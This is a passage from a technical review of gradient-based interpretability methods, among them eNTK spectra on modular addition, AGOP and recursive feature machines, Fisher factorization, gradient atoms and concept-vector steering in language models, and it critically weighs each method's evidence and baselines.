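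The overlap score adds the squared cosines between all eigenvectors in a group and all 28 waves in a family, so a perfect match scores 28. Matching groups and families scored as high as 27.54 and 26.53, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors. A random 56-dimensional subspace of the 841 dimensions captures 56/841 of each wave on average, which gives about 1.9 for 28 waves, close to the random-vector score. With moduli of 19, 23 and 31, the group sizes again matched the formula (36, 44 and 60).

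These scores are high, but they compare whole subspaces. Together, the 28 waves in a can build every function of a that averages to zero, so the first group would score just as well against any other complete set of such functions, for example a set with one function that tests whether a is 7, another that tests whether a is 12, and so on. The scores show that the leading eigenvectors respond to a and b separately, but not that the network uses waves.

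In an earlier version of the paper, Lin recovered individual waves by rotating the eigenvectors within each group. Lin looked for directions whose scores change as little as possible between neighbouring values of a, and then did the same for b. Lin acknowledges adding this preference for smoothness by hand. The preference is strong because the smoothest perpendicular functions on a circle of 29 numbers are always sines and cosines, whatever the network does.

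The second group also includes the waves in a − b, which the network computes but does not use. The hidden units produce these waves by squaring their inputs, and the waves cancel before they reach the output. They still appear in the kernel, just as h₁ dominated the parameter gradients in the earlier two-activation example even though the output did not depend on it.

### A cliff before training

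The first cliff is already present at initialization, when all the weights are random. Lin traces this to the data's format. Each entry of the first layer's kernel contains the inner product of two inputs, which counts how many of their two numbers they share. If they share neither, the entry is zero.

The spectrum is easy to work out for a very wide network. With many random hidden units, the rest of the kernel entry is also proportional to the count of shared numbers, so the whole entry is proportional to its square: 0, 1 or 4. Over all 841 pairs, that matrix has the following eigenvalues:

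| Eigenvalue | How many | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | The same score for every pair |
| 31 | 56 | Functions of a alone or of b alone, averaging to zero |
| 2 | 784 | Everything else |

The group of 56 thus comes from the input format and the architecture, and it would be there even if the network were about to be trained on multiplication instead. The 56 eigenvalues are also equal, so at this stage the kernel gives waves no more weight than any other functions of a or b. One could therefore have predicted before training the space in which the network's Fourier features lie, but not that the network would use those features, although Lin suggests that this too was perhaps predictable.

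Lin reads the number of features from the position of the drop in this spectrum, where the 58th eigenvalue is about 15 times smaller than the 57th. Neither the entropy effective rank (about 385) nor the participation ratio (187) would have recovered that number, because the 784 small eigenvalues together hold 47% of the total.

The second cliff is better evidence of learning because it was absent at the start and appeared when the network grokked. The eigenvalues jumped at this transition, but the eigenvectors changed more gradually. They began to turn towards the waves in a + b and a − b well before test accuracy rose, and kept turning afterwards. For this network, the size of the eigenvalues was the better marker of grokking.

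### A transformer with its own frequencies

Lin repeated the test on a one-layer transformer, which learns modular addition using only a few key frequencies. These frequencies can vary between training runs, so the input format cannot determine them. A match with waves at those frequencies is therefore more informative than a match with a complete set of waves.

The transformer has no LayerNorm, which normally rescales activations to a standard size. Its layers therefore have kernels of very different scales, and the largest ones dominate the full kernel, which is their sum. If the activations entering one layer are ten times larger than those entering another, its kernel entries are about a hundred times larger, all else being equal. The spectrum of the full kernel may therefore reflect the scale of the layers more than the features in them. Lin avoided this problem by decomposing each layer's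 kernel separately.

The table gives results for four of the training runs, in order of accuracy. The highest possible score is two for each key frequency.

| Accuracy on new pairs | Highest possible score | Attention layer, waves in a and b | Final layer, waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3.73 | 3.94 |
| 96.9% | 8 | 6.65 | 6.41 |
| 91.9% | 6 | 4.65 | 4.26 |
| 67.0% | 8 | 5.03 | 4.36 |

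Control scores never exceeded 0.32. The leading directions of the attention layer match the separate numbers and those of the final layer match their sum, the order in which the network has to compute them. The match is weaker in less accurate runs, falling from 93% of the maximum in the best run to 63% in the worst for the attention layer, and from 98.5% to 54.5% for the final layer. There were only four runs, but we would expect this pattern if the directions reflected what each network had learned.

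Part of this result can be obtained without gradients. Lin shows that the final layer's kernel is exactly the table of inner products between the activations entering that layer, so its eigenvectors are the ones that uncentred PCA of those activations would give. The same is true, up to a constant, for the output weights of the feed-forward block just before it. Only the earlier layers can test whether sensitivity reveals anything beyond activation variance, and the waves in a and b there are close to the network's input.

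### Superposition

The earlier version of the paper included a test, since removed, on the compression networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each network must store 50 features in 10 or 40 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature counts 80% as much in the loss as the one before. Lin computed the kernel on 500 examples, treating every pair of example and output as a separate row.

In every case the spectrum dropped sharply at two points. One drop came after the 50th eigenvalue, matching the true number of features. The position of the other matched the number of features the network could reconstruct well. This held even when 50 features shared 10 hidden dimensions. The network has 500 weights, so perpendicular directions in parameter space can still separate the features.

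Matching individual eigenvectors to features took more adjustment. Lin multiplied each output's gradients by a power of the corresponding feature's importance. The theoretically recommended power weights the kernel by importance itself, so the last feature counts for about 0.002% as much as the first. With that power, the leading eigenvectors matched only the important features. Lin tried other powers and found a nearly one-to-one match with all 50 features when the last counted for about 4% as much as the first. Choosing that power requires knowing the true features.

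The task also makes a match easier to get than it would be elsewhere. The network has one output for each feature, and Lin compares each eigenvector with a feature vector that is zero except on that feature's output. An eigenvector confined to a single output would match that output's feature for that reason alone. A language model's outputs are words, and most of the properties a researcher might look for have no output of their own.

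### Grammar in a language model

Lin ran a test on real text with Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 windows of text from a collection of simple children's stories. Lin compared the 25 leading directions from each layer with 14 grammatical labels, such as noun, plural or past tense, that an automatic tagger gave to the word following each window.

For each label, Lin compared the best eNTK direction with the best direction from PCA of activations, using AUROC. This is the probability that a random window with the label scores higher than a random window without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eNTK direction had the higher AUROC on every label but one.

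Lin then repeated the test on three new samples of text. The eNTK scored higher than activation PCA in 36 of 41 comparisons, by an average of about 0.03. The five exceptions were three labels in the second sample and two in the third. Past tense was among the easiest labels, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. The hardest, such as third person and singular number, scored between 0.76 and 0.83.

The windows that score highest on a direction show more clearly what it responds to. For one direction in layer 16, all 20 top windows come just before a verb in its base form. Fifteen of them end in "to", as in "started to", and the other five end in phrases such as "didn't" and "you can", so the direction responds to something more general than the last word of the window. A noun direction in layer 15 is harder to judge, because 17 of its top 20 windows end in "the" or "her". It may respond to that last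 word rather than to the noun that follows, though the two are closely related for a network that predicts the next word.

Picking the best of many directions inflates the scores, but it cannot account for most of them. Gemma-3-270M has 18 layers, which gives 450 candidate directions for each label. If the scores were random, the best direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.59 for a label that applies to 128 windows, and about 0.67 for one that applies to 30, the smallest number Lin allowed. The lowest winning score in the three repeat samples was 0.76. The selection matters more for comparisons between methods and for claims about where a feature is. For example, the best direction for verbs was in layer 12 in the first sample, layer 16 in the second and layer 14 in the third.

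Activation PCA is also a weak baseline, given its poor record at detecting concepts. The labels describe the next word, which the model's outputs predict, so they favor output gradients. PCA of the outputs themselves would be a fairer baseline. Lin's results are also correlational. Nobody has yet removed one of these directions from Gemma and tested whether the model becomes worse at handling infinitives.

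### Families of superconductors

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, applied the same kernel to a network that uses the elements in a material to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. They treated two compounds as close if the network's output gradients for them were similar, placed 16,414 compounds on a map that preserves these distances, and divided the map into eight clusters. Two dimensions captured 92% of the variance.

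Several clusters matched known families, including the copper-based and iron-based superconductors, although the network was trained without these labels. Kaplan and colleagues named the clusters afterwards by inspecting the 200 compounds nearest each centre, and found some hard to name. They also report that two heavy-fermion materials, CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂, lie close together although they have no elements in common. This is a striking case, but they picked it from a very large number of possible neighbours.

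To test whether the kernel contains what the network learned, they used it to predict the temperatures by regression. The average error was 2.24 degrees, close to the network's own 2.11, which is good evidence that the trained gradients contain most of the information behind the predictions. The kernel of the untrained network gave an error of 21.7 degrees. The network's average prediction was 17.5 degrees, so predicting zero for every compound would have given a smaller error, of roughly 17.5 degrees. The untrained kernel's regression therefore probably failed for some technical reason, and its error is a poor measure of how much the geometry improved with training.

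### Gradients collected over a training run

An informal experiment shows that a short spectrum can explain little by itself. In the forum post *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, a researcher trained a small network on handwritten digits, collected the batch gradients from about 2,000 steps into a matrix and computed its singular values. The researcher hoped the matrix's components would correspond to stages in the growth of the network's abilities, or to separate parts of its behaviour.

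The post counts every singular value above 10% of the largest. The average over ten runs was 92.5, which the researcher describes as under 5% of the roughly 2,000 one would expect if nothing interesting were going on. But each run used a random sample of 400 steps, so it could have at most 400 non-zero singular values, and 92.5 is 23% of that. The 5% figure is fair only if the count would stay the same with all 2,000 steps, as a comparison of samples of 300 and 400 steps suggested. The count depends even more on the cut-off. The researcher estimates that a 15% cut-off would leave about 40 singular values and a 5% cut-off about 200.

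A reply to the post pointed out that shrinking gradients could produce the same result. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is orthogonal to all the others, and the nth step has length 1/n. The steps span 1,000 dimensions, but only ten singular values are at least 10% of the largest. Another reply proposed null tests, such as training on noise, shuffling the pixels or leaving out some of the digits. The researcher agreed that random matrices would be a better baseline than 2,000 equal values.

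The post lists possible interpretations of the components without testing them. One commenter tried a similar decomposition on a network that had grokked modular addition and whose algorithm researchers already knew. Only five singular values passed the 10% cut-off. The first component appeared to hold the memorised training data, and subtracting it made the network generalise better. The other four were hard to interpret, although the commenter knew which waves to look for. The network uses five key frequencies, so these four components could not have matched them one to one.

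This failure is not directly comparable with Lin's success on the same kind of task. Lin compared examples at one point in training, whereas these matrices mix differences between examples with changes in the network. Lin also matched groups of eigenvectors to families of waves, while the commenter tried to interpret single components.

### Clustering gradients

Principal directions must be perpendicular, so they mix features whose gradients are not perpendicular. Several methods drop this requirement. The oldest, which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2023, sorts examples into groups with similar gradients. It is based on the theory that a language model consists of many separate modules and that each prediction relies on just one. If so, examples that use the same module should have similar gradients.

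Clustering assigns each sentence to a single group, but Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, point out that a sentence that could continue in several ways needs at least one module for each continuation. Researchers had therefore applied clustering only to words that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which favours simple linguistic patterns. The gradient of one word's probability also gives little information about what pushed the model towards other words.

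### Factorizing per-example Fisher matrices

Matena and Raffel replace each example's gradient with a Fisher matrix that accounts for all of the example's predicted probabilities. They then look for shared directions h₁, h₂, … such that every example's matrix is approximately a sum of the matrices hⱼhⱼᵀ with non-negative weights. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and the directions. Random projections keep the size manageable, and each matrix is first scaled to the same norm so that a few examples with large gradients do not dominate.

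Keeping the examples separate makes it possible to find directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose half of the examples have the gradient (1, 0) and the other half have (0.6, 0.8). The principal directions of the average matrix are the sum and the difference of these two vectors, scaled to unit length, and neither matches the gradient of any example. The individual matrices come in only two kinds, so a factorization with two components can recover both original directions.

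Most of the tests used a language model with 360 million parameters on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions by topic, identifying what a customer wants, and answering trivia questions. The components were often easy to describe. One responded to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year someone died. Human raters saw a common theme in the top examples of 78% of the components for the topic task and 90% for the trivia task, but in at most 3% of random groups.

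Matena and Raffel compared their factorization with principal components of the gradients. They first counted the components whose top 16 examples all received the same prediction from the model. These made up 69% of the factorization's components on the sentiment task and 36% on the topic task, compared with 20% and 1% of the principal components. Almost 100% of clusters met this criterion on both tasks, which Matena and Raffel count against clustering. When several components contribute to a decision, the others should sometimes outweigh any one of them, so Matena and Raffel also looked for components whose top examples have the same correct label but not the same prediction. On the customer task, they found this in 20.5% of the factorization's components, 0.2% of the principal components and none of the clusters.

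They also moved the parameters along each direction to see which examples it affected. The table gives the change in predictions on a component's top examples, divided by the change on random examples.

| Method | Sentiment | Topics | Customer requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization of Fisher matrices | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| The same, using one gradient per example | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
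| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Principal components of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

This is causal evidence, which Lin's tests do not provide. Moving the parameters along a component has the most effect on the examples that the component picks out. Greater overall sensitivity does not explain the factorization's results, because the top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than the random examples.

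Principal components do badly here, but the comparison may understate what the leading ones can do. Matena and Raffel kept 512 or 2,048 components, depending on the task, and tested a random selection of them. Most of that selection would come from far down the spectrum, where individual eigenvectors are unstable. Results for the first ten or twenty would be more relevant, because researchers usually interpret only the leading directions. We might still expect a low ratio from these. The first principal direction changes outputs most across the whole dataset, so it is unlikely to affect only one narrow group of examples. Matena and Raffel suggest that principal components capture such broad patterns.

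Matena and Raffel also tested whether the components contain knowledge that the model doesn't use. The model's accuracy at judging sentiment was 63.8% with no worked examples in its prompt and 91.6% with six. They built a classifier from the components of the model when it was prompted without examples. The classifier adds up the weights of the components whose top examples are mostly positive, does the same for the negative ones and chooses the larger total. It reached 88.7% accuracy and agreed with the six-example model on 89% of the reviews, so the model could apparently tell the two classes apart even without examples. The same classifier reached 84.8% with clusters and 65.3% with principal components. The last figure is hard to interpret because principal components can have negative weights, which the classifier was not designed to handle.

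The researcher chooses the number of components according to how finely they want to divide the model's behaviour, because the factorization does not determine it. As the number rose from 32 to 2,048, the fit improved steadily, even on new examples, and general components split into more specific ones. For a given number, different random starting points gave similar results, so the components are reproducible.

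### Sparse components of training gradients

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, March 2026) applied a related idea to fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from additional examples. The model was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added parameters, which were spread over 136 small modules.

1. Compute the loss gradient for each of the 5,000 examples.
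2. In each module, keep only the components along the 50 leading eigenvectors of an approximate Fisher matrix, which leaves 6,800 numbers per example.
3. Divide each component by the square root of its eigenvalue and scale every gradient to the same length.
4. Find 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient.

The method thus starts with something close to principal directions and then discards their ranking. Rosser argues that without the third step, the most sensitive directions would dominate the result and obscure differences in meaning. This reverses the usual assumption that the directions with the largest eigenvalues are the most informative.

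Rosser measured each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its 20 strongest examples. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and these corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The atoms reflected the type of task more than its subject, so arithmetic and editing had atoms but science and history did not.

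The number of atoms is no better as a count of behaviours, because several atoms can share one behaviour. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, three were for grammar correction and five for writing code. The results also depended on the penalty that keeps the reconstructions sparse. A typical atom involved about 2,500 examples instead of 100 when the penalty was ten times weaker, and every coefficient was zero when it was ten times stronger.

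Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters or subtracted them, and measured each atom's effect on 100 questions. The table gives the most extreme result in each direction across ten combinations of strength and sign.

| Behaviour | Coherence of the atom | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes or no first | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writes code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
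| Asks for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Uses bullet points | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Uses numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bullet points is the most convincing result, because damage to the model would not produce them. But the effect was not very selective. About 40 of the 100 questions were neutral and did not call for a list, so at a rate of 94% the model used bullet points on most of those too. The decreases are weaker evidence, because Rosser notes that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom, and an incoherent model would also stop answering yes or no. Rosser's main results do not include a control with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much of each decrease comes from general damage.

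The tests also include no comparison with principal components, so it is unclear whether sparsity was necessary. Coherence, which measures how similar the gradients of an atom's examples are, was a poor guide to how well the atom could change the model. The atom with the largest steering effect had a coherence of only 0.103, and the most coherent of the five raised the rate of its behaviour by just 12 percentage points.

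## Gradients with respect to inputs and activations

A principal direction in parameter space is a list of changes to millions of weights, so researchers interpret it indirectly, from the examples whose outputs it affects. Principal directions of gradients with respect to the network's input have one entry per input variable, so researchers can display those of an image classifier as images.

The resulting matrix is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a function f and examples x₁ to x_N,

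AGOP = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓf(xₙ) ∇ₓf(xₙ)ᵀ.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the uncentred covariance of gradients taken with respect to the input x instead of the parameters θ. For a unit vector v, vᵀ(AGOP)v is therefore the mean squared slope of the network function f along v. If the network has several outputs, the outer products of their gradients are summed. The same definition applies inside a network if we treat the activations entering a layer as the input and the rest of the network as the function.

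### A function of one direction

For f(x) = sin(w·x), the chain rule gives the gradient cos(w·x) w, so every gradient points along w and only the length and sign vary. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is therefore c wwᵀ, where c is the average of cos²(w·x). Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w, with eigenvalue c|w|².

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the values of w·x are spread evenly over full cycles, so that c = ½. The eigenvalues are 12.5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 0 along (0.8, −0.6). Moving an input along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change 3x₁ + 4x₂, so the output stays the same.

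The gradient of this function with respect to its parameters w is instead cos(w·x) x, which points along the input. Its covariance is a weighted covariance of the data, whose leading direction need not be related to w.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) shows which input directions affect a function's output, but not how the output varies along them. The AGOPs of sin(w·x) and (w·x)² have the same leading eigenvector and an effective rank of 1, although the sine can separate inputs into many alternating bands. The AGOP also depends on the probe set. If w·x equals π/2 for every example, the gradient of the sine is zero at all of them, so its AGOP is the zero matrix.

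*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several names for functions that vary only within a small subspace, including multi-index functions and functions with active subspaces. The AGOP of such a function has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the subspace has dimensions.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets each diagonal entry, the mean squared slope for one input variable, as that variable's importance. The entry depends on the variable's units. If a length is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its slope is 100 times smaller and its diagonal entry 10,000 times smaller, although the function has not changed. The problem is mild for pixels, which share a scale, but serious for a table of ages and incomes unless the columns are standardised.

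### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the AGOP predicts the weights of a trained layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix, their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a law) is

WᵀW ∝ AGOP at the layer's input.

For a unit direction v, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so it measures how much the layer amplifies that direction. The ansatz therefore means that a layer amplifies each direction in proportion to that direction's influence on the output.

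Part of the agreement between WᵀW and the AGOP follows from the chain rule. The gradient at a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient at its output, so the AGOP equals WᵀMW, where M is the average outer product of the gradients at the layer's output. Both matrices therefore map to zero any direction that W maps to zero. If the later layers are equally sensitive to every direction in this layer's output, M is a multiple of the identity and the ansatz holds exactly. Later layers with random weights come close to this. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' most general theorem covers that case when the later layers are very wide, and it allows any first-layer weights. A close match is therefore evidence of learning only if the comparison removes the effect of the starting weights.

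In their main experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular classification tasks. They subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The median correlation between WᵀW and the average gradient outer product (AGOP) was above 0.85, and was consistently higher than the correlation between WᵀW and its value before training.

They also trained networks to recognise facial attributes in photographs. The first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling, and the leading eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same when displayed as images. Deeper layers matched less closely. In a narrower network trained to detect rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the others.

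The lipstick experiment is the best evidence that the AGOP shows which input features a network uses. A network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonal of its AGOP was large around the eyes instead of the mouth. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, while replacing the eye region that the AGOP highlighted lowered it by 27.2 points. These replacements confirmed that the AGOP had identified a shortcut that nobody had planted.

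#### The exponent

Two matrices can be highly correlated even when their spectra differ greatly. Suppose a two-layer linear network outputs 4x₁ and x₂, so its AGOP is diag(16, 1). Weight decay tends to balance the layers, so each layer multiplies x₁ by 2 and x₂ by 1. Then WᵀW is diag(4, 1), which is the square root of the AGOP. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right exponent for a linear network with L layers is 1/L.

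The two matrices in this example have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the wrong exponent would be hard to detect from similarity alone. But squaring the eigenvalues lowers the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.25, as in the earlier comparison of the Hessian with the loss-gradient covariance. A match between the weights and the AGOP is therefore much better evidence for the leading directions than for how many there are. Later work often uses the square root. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) does, and notes that the similarity is usually high but below 1, depending on the initialization, architecture, data and training procedure.

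### Recursive feature machines

Any differentiable model has an AGOP, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to give feature learning to a method that lacks it. A kernel machine predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example. With a standard kernel, the similarity depends on ordinary distance, which counts every input direction equally. The recursive feature machine replaces this with the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) and learns M:

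1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

The new distance gives less weight to directions that hardly affect the fitted function. Examples that differ only in those directions then become similar, which makes the next fit easier.

On the 121 tasks, this method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without step 3, 82.0% for random forests and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 face-attribute tasks, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. The two models share only the data and the task, which suggests that the problem mostly determines the leading direction. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) reports a similar result on a task with a known polynomial rule,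 where the trained network's AGOP resembles the AGOP computed from the rule.

This resemblance is not guaranteed, because the AGOP describes the fitted function and the fit may be poor. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves recovery for multi-index models. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a setting in which the share of the AGOP's trace in the relevant directions tends to zero, even if the AGOP is averaged over unlimited new inputs. More probe examples make the AGOP of a fitted function more accurate, but they can't correct a function that depends on the wrong directions.

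#### Modular addition without a neural network

Recursive feature machines can also grok. *Emergence in non-neural models* reports this for modular arithmetic, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the experiment for addition modulo 61, training on half of the pairs. After 75 iterations, the machine answered every test pair correctly, and the improvement came late, as it does in neural networks.

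The learned matrix consists of circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference modulo 61. Every circulant matrix has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. Finding waves in this matrix therefore shows that the method has learned the symmetry of the task, but only the eigenvalues could show that it relies on particular frequencies.

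Boix-Adsera and colleagues also ran the algorithm with a different update rule in place of the AGOP. It solved the task equally well but learned a different circulant matrix, so more than one set of features works for this task. They conclude that random circulant matrices are probably enough.

### A rival law and a counterexample

The alternative update comes from a law that Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive instead of conjecturing. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero, so

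λW + (1/N) Σ (loss gradient at the layer's output) hₙᵀ = 0,

where hₙ is the layer's input on example n. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns each gradient at the layer's output into the gradient at its input, and gives

WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σ (loss gradient at the layer's input) hₙᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT). It is exact and has no exponent to tune. The matrix on its right-hand side pairs each gradient with an activation instead of with itself, so it is not a gradient covariance.

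In image classifiers with five hidden layers, FACT generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did after training converged, but it matched them poorly for most of training. FACT also requires weight decay. In the kernel algorithm, the two rules performed almost identically on the tabular tasks (85.2% for FACT and 85.1% for the AGOP), so good predictions are not evidence for either law.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually works. For a common family of kernels, the AGOP and a version of FACT are both sums of the same terms over pairs of examples, but each weights the terms by a different measure of similarity. In the modular addition experiment, the two measures were almost exactly proportional.

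They then construct a case in which the laws disagree. A network with squared hidden units learns the rule

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

All but about 1 in 100,000 examples are the same input, (1, 1, 0, 0). In the rest, each variable is 0, 1 or 2 at random. At the common input, the slopes are 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄, so the AGOP consists almost entirely of x₁ and x₂. But the network must fit the rare examples too, where the term x₃x₄ has a coefficient 50 times as large, and it uses most of its weights for that term. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

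The example is deliberately extreme, but the problem is common. The AGOP correctly describes what the output responds to on typical inputs, so it gives almost no weight to a feature that the network has learned but rarely uses.

### When activations, weights and gradients align

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader law, the canonical representation hypothesis. At each layer's input, they compare three matrices: the uncentred covariance of the activations, that of the loss gradients, and WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. At the layer's output, they compare the corresponding covariances and WWᵀ. They predict that the three matrices in each set become proportional to one another, giving six pairwise alignments in total. They argue that noise in the gradients spreads the activations out, weight decay shrinks them,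 and the two effects must balance by the end of training.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that if all six alignments hold, every matrix is proportional to a projection, so its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. Effective rank would then equal the number of active dimensions in the layer, but the individual principal directions would be arbitrary. PCA of the activations would find the same subspace as PCA of the gradients, so there would be no need to compute gradients to find it.

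In the image classifier ResNet-18, all six alignments held well in the last two fully connected layers. They tend to be weaker in earlier layers. Ziyin and colleagues explain that updates never stop fluctuating in ordinary training, which prevents an exact balance, and that this matters most where the updates have high rank. When only some of the alignments hold, their theory predicts that the matrices are related by powers of one another, and most of the positive exponents they measured were between 1/3 and 3. GPT-2's final layer, where the directions of greatest variance have little effect on the output, appears to be far from full alignment.

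The input AGOP is a property of the function a network computes, so it does not determine the hidden layers. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a target that depends on a single input direction. Every network that fits this target exactly has the same input AGOP, even if its hidden units do not line up with that direction.

### Concept vectors for steering language models

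The most practical use of the AGOP so far is finding directions that change what a language model writes. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) starts from prompts labelled by whether they involve a concept, such as harmful content or Shakespearean English.

1. Record the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
2. For each layer, train a recursive feature machine to predict the label from the activations.
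3. Take the leading eigenvector of that predictor's AGOP as the layer's concept vector.
4. While the model writes, add a multiple of each concept vector to the activations in its layer.

The gradients here belong to the predictor, not the language model. The concept vector is the direction that most affects the predictor's output, and it might have no effect on the language model. Steering tests this directly, because adding a vector that has no effect on the model would not change its text. Beaglehole and colleagues used steering to change the text's language, style and honesty, and they combined several concepts by adding their vectors.

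Recursive feature machines have a small advantage over simpler methods for detecting concepts. On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, Beaglehole and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy by combining recursive feature machines across layers, and 93.5% by combining logistic regression the same way. With only the best single layer, logistic regression was more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.6%. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from combining layers.

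Steering also depends heavily on which token the activations are read from, a choice unrelated to gradients. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They varied only this token, choosing among four that end every prompt, and the average success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. One token worked for 99% of moods but only 10% of fears, while another worked for about 73% of moods and 75% of fears.

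Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the average to 78% by choosing, in each layer, the token with the highest attention to the words that introduce the concept. They saw similar patterns with PCA and linear regression, so the AGOP does not cause the problem. Failing to steer a model with one vector is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

This approach can only search for a concept specified in advance. Radhakrishnan compared it in MIT News to fishing with bait for one species instead of using a big net. Unlike the unsupervised methods in earlier sections, this approach cannot reveal a feature that nobody has labeled.

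### Sensitive directions in ten language models

Bell computed the loss gradient in ten language models with respect to the internal state halfway through each model, at the last token of a short text, and found the 128 leading directions of the gradient's uncentred covariance. Bell then either removed the state's component along these directions or kept only that component, and ran the remaining layers as usual. Bell reports the results of these changes for nine of the models.

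The table gives the median change in the predicted distribution for the next token, in nats.

| Model | Dimensions of the state | Examples | Share of squared gradient in top 128 | Change after removing them | Change after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2,000 | 56% | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 2,000 | 55% | 6.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 2,000 | 53% | 7.01 | 4.26 |
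| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 58% | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 2,000 | 58% | 0.023 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 2,000 | 67% | 0.013 | 3.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 99% | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 99% | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5,120 | 200 | 99% | 0.058 | 8.85 |

In the six newer models, removing the supposedly most sensitive directions barely changed the predictions, and keeping only those directions destroyed them.

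#### Sensitivity and information

A component's importance depends on its variance as well as on how sensitive the outputs are to it, so this result is not a paradox. Suppose a state has two components, h₁ = ±0.01 and h₂ = ±1, and the network has two outputs, 10h₁ and h₂. The AGOP is diag(100, 1), so h₁ accounts for 99% of the sensitivity. But setting h₁ to zero changes the first output by only 0.1, while setting h₂ to zero changes the second by 1. Most of the outputs' variation across inputs therefore comes from h₂, even though the outputs are less sensitive to it.

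Later layers may also compensate for a missing component. Bell favours this explanation for the newer models, because gradients at the original state do not predict the effect of a change as large as removing a component.

A swap test on Mistral-7B seems to confirm Bell's conclusion that the model's predictions depend on the part of its state outside the 128 sensitive directions. Bell took 25 pairs of unrelated texts, A and B, and exchanged parts of their states. When A's state received B's component along the 128 directions, the model's top prediction still matched A's in 96% of cases. When it received everything else from B, the top prediction matched A's in 12% of cases and B's in 52%.

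#### What 200 examples can support

A simpler explanation for the three largest models is that the 128 directions may not be especially sensitive. Bell checked this by computing the directions from 200 texts and testing them on 200 others. The directions held about 99% of the squared gradient in the texts used to find them, but only 5% to 7% in the new texts, compared with 2.5% to 3.1% for random directions. The 99% is higher than the roughly 72% expected from gradients with no preferred direction, probably because a few texts with very large gradients dominated each sample.

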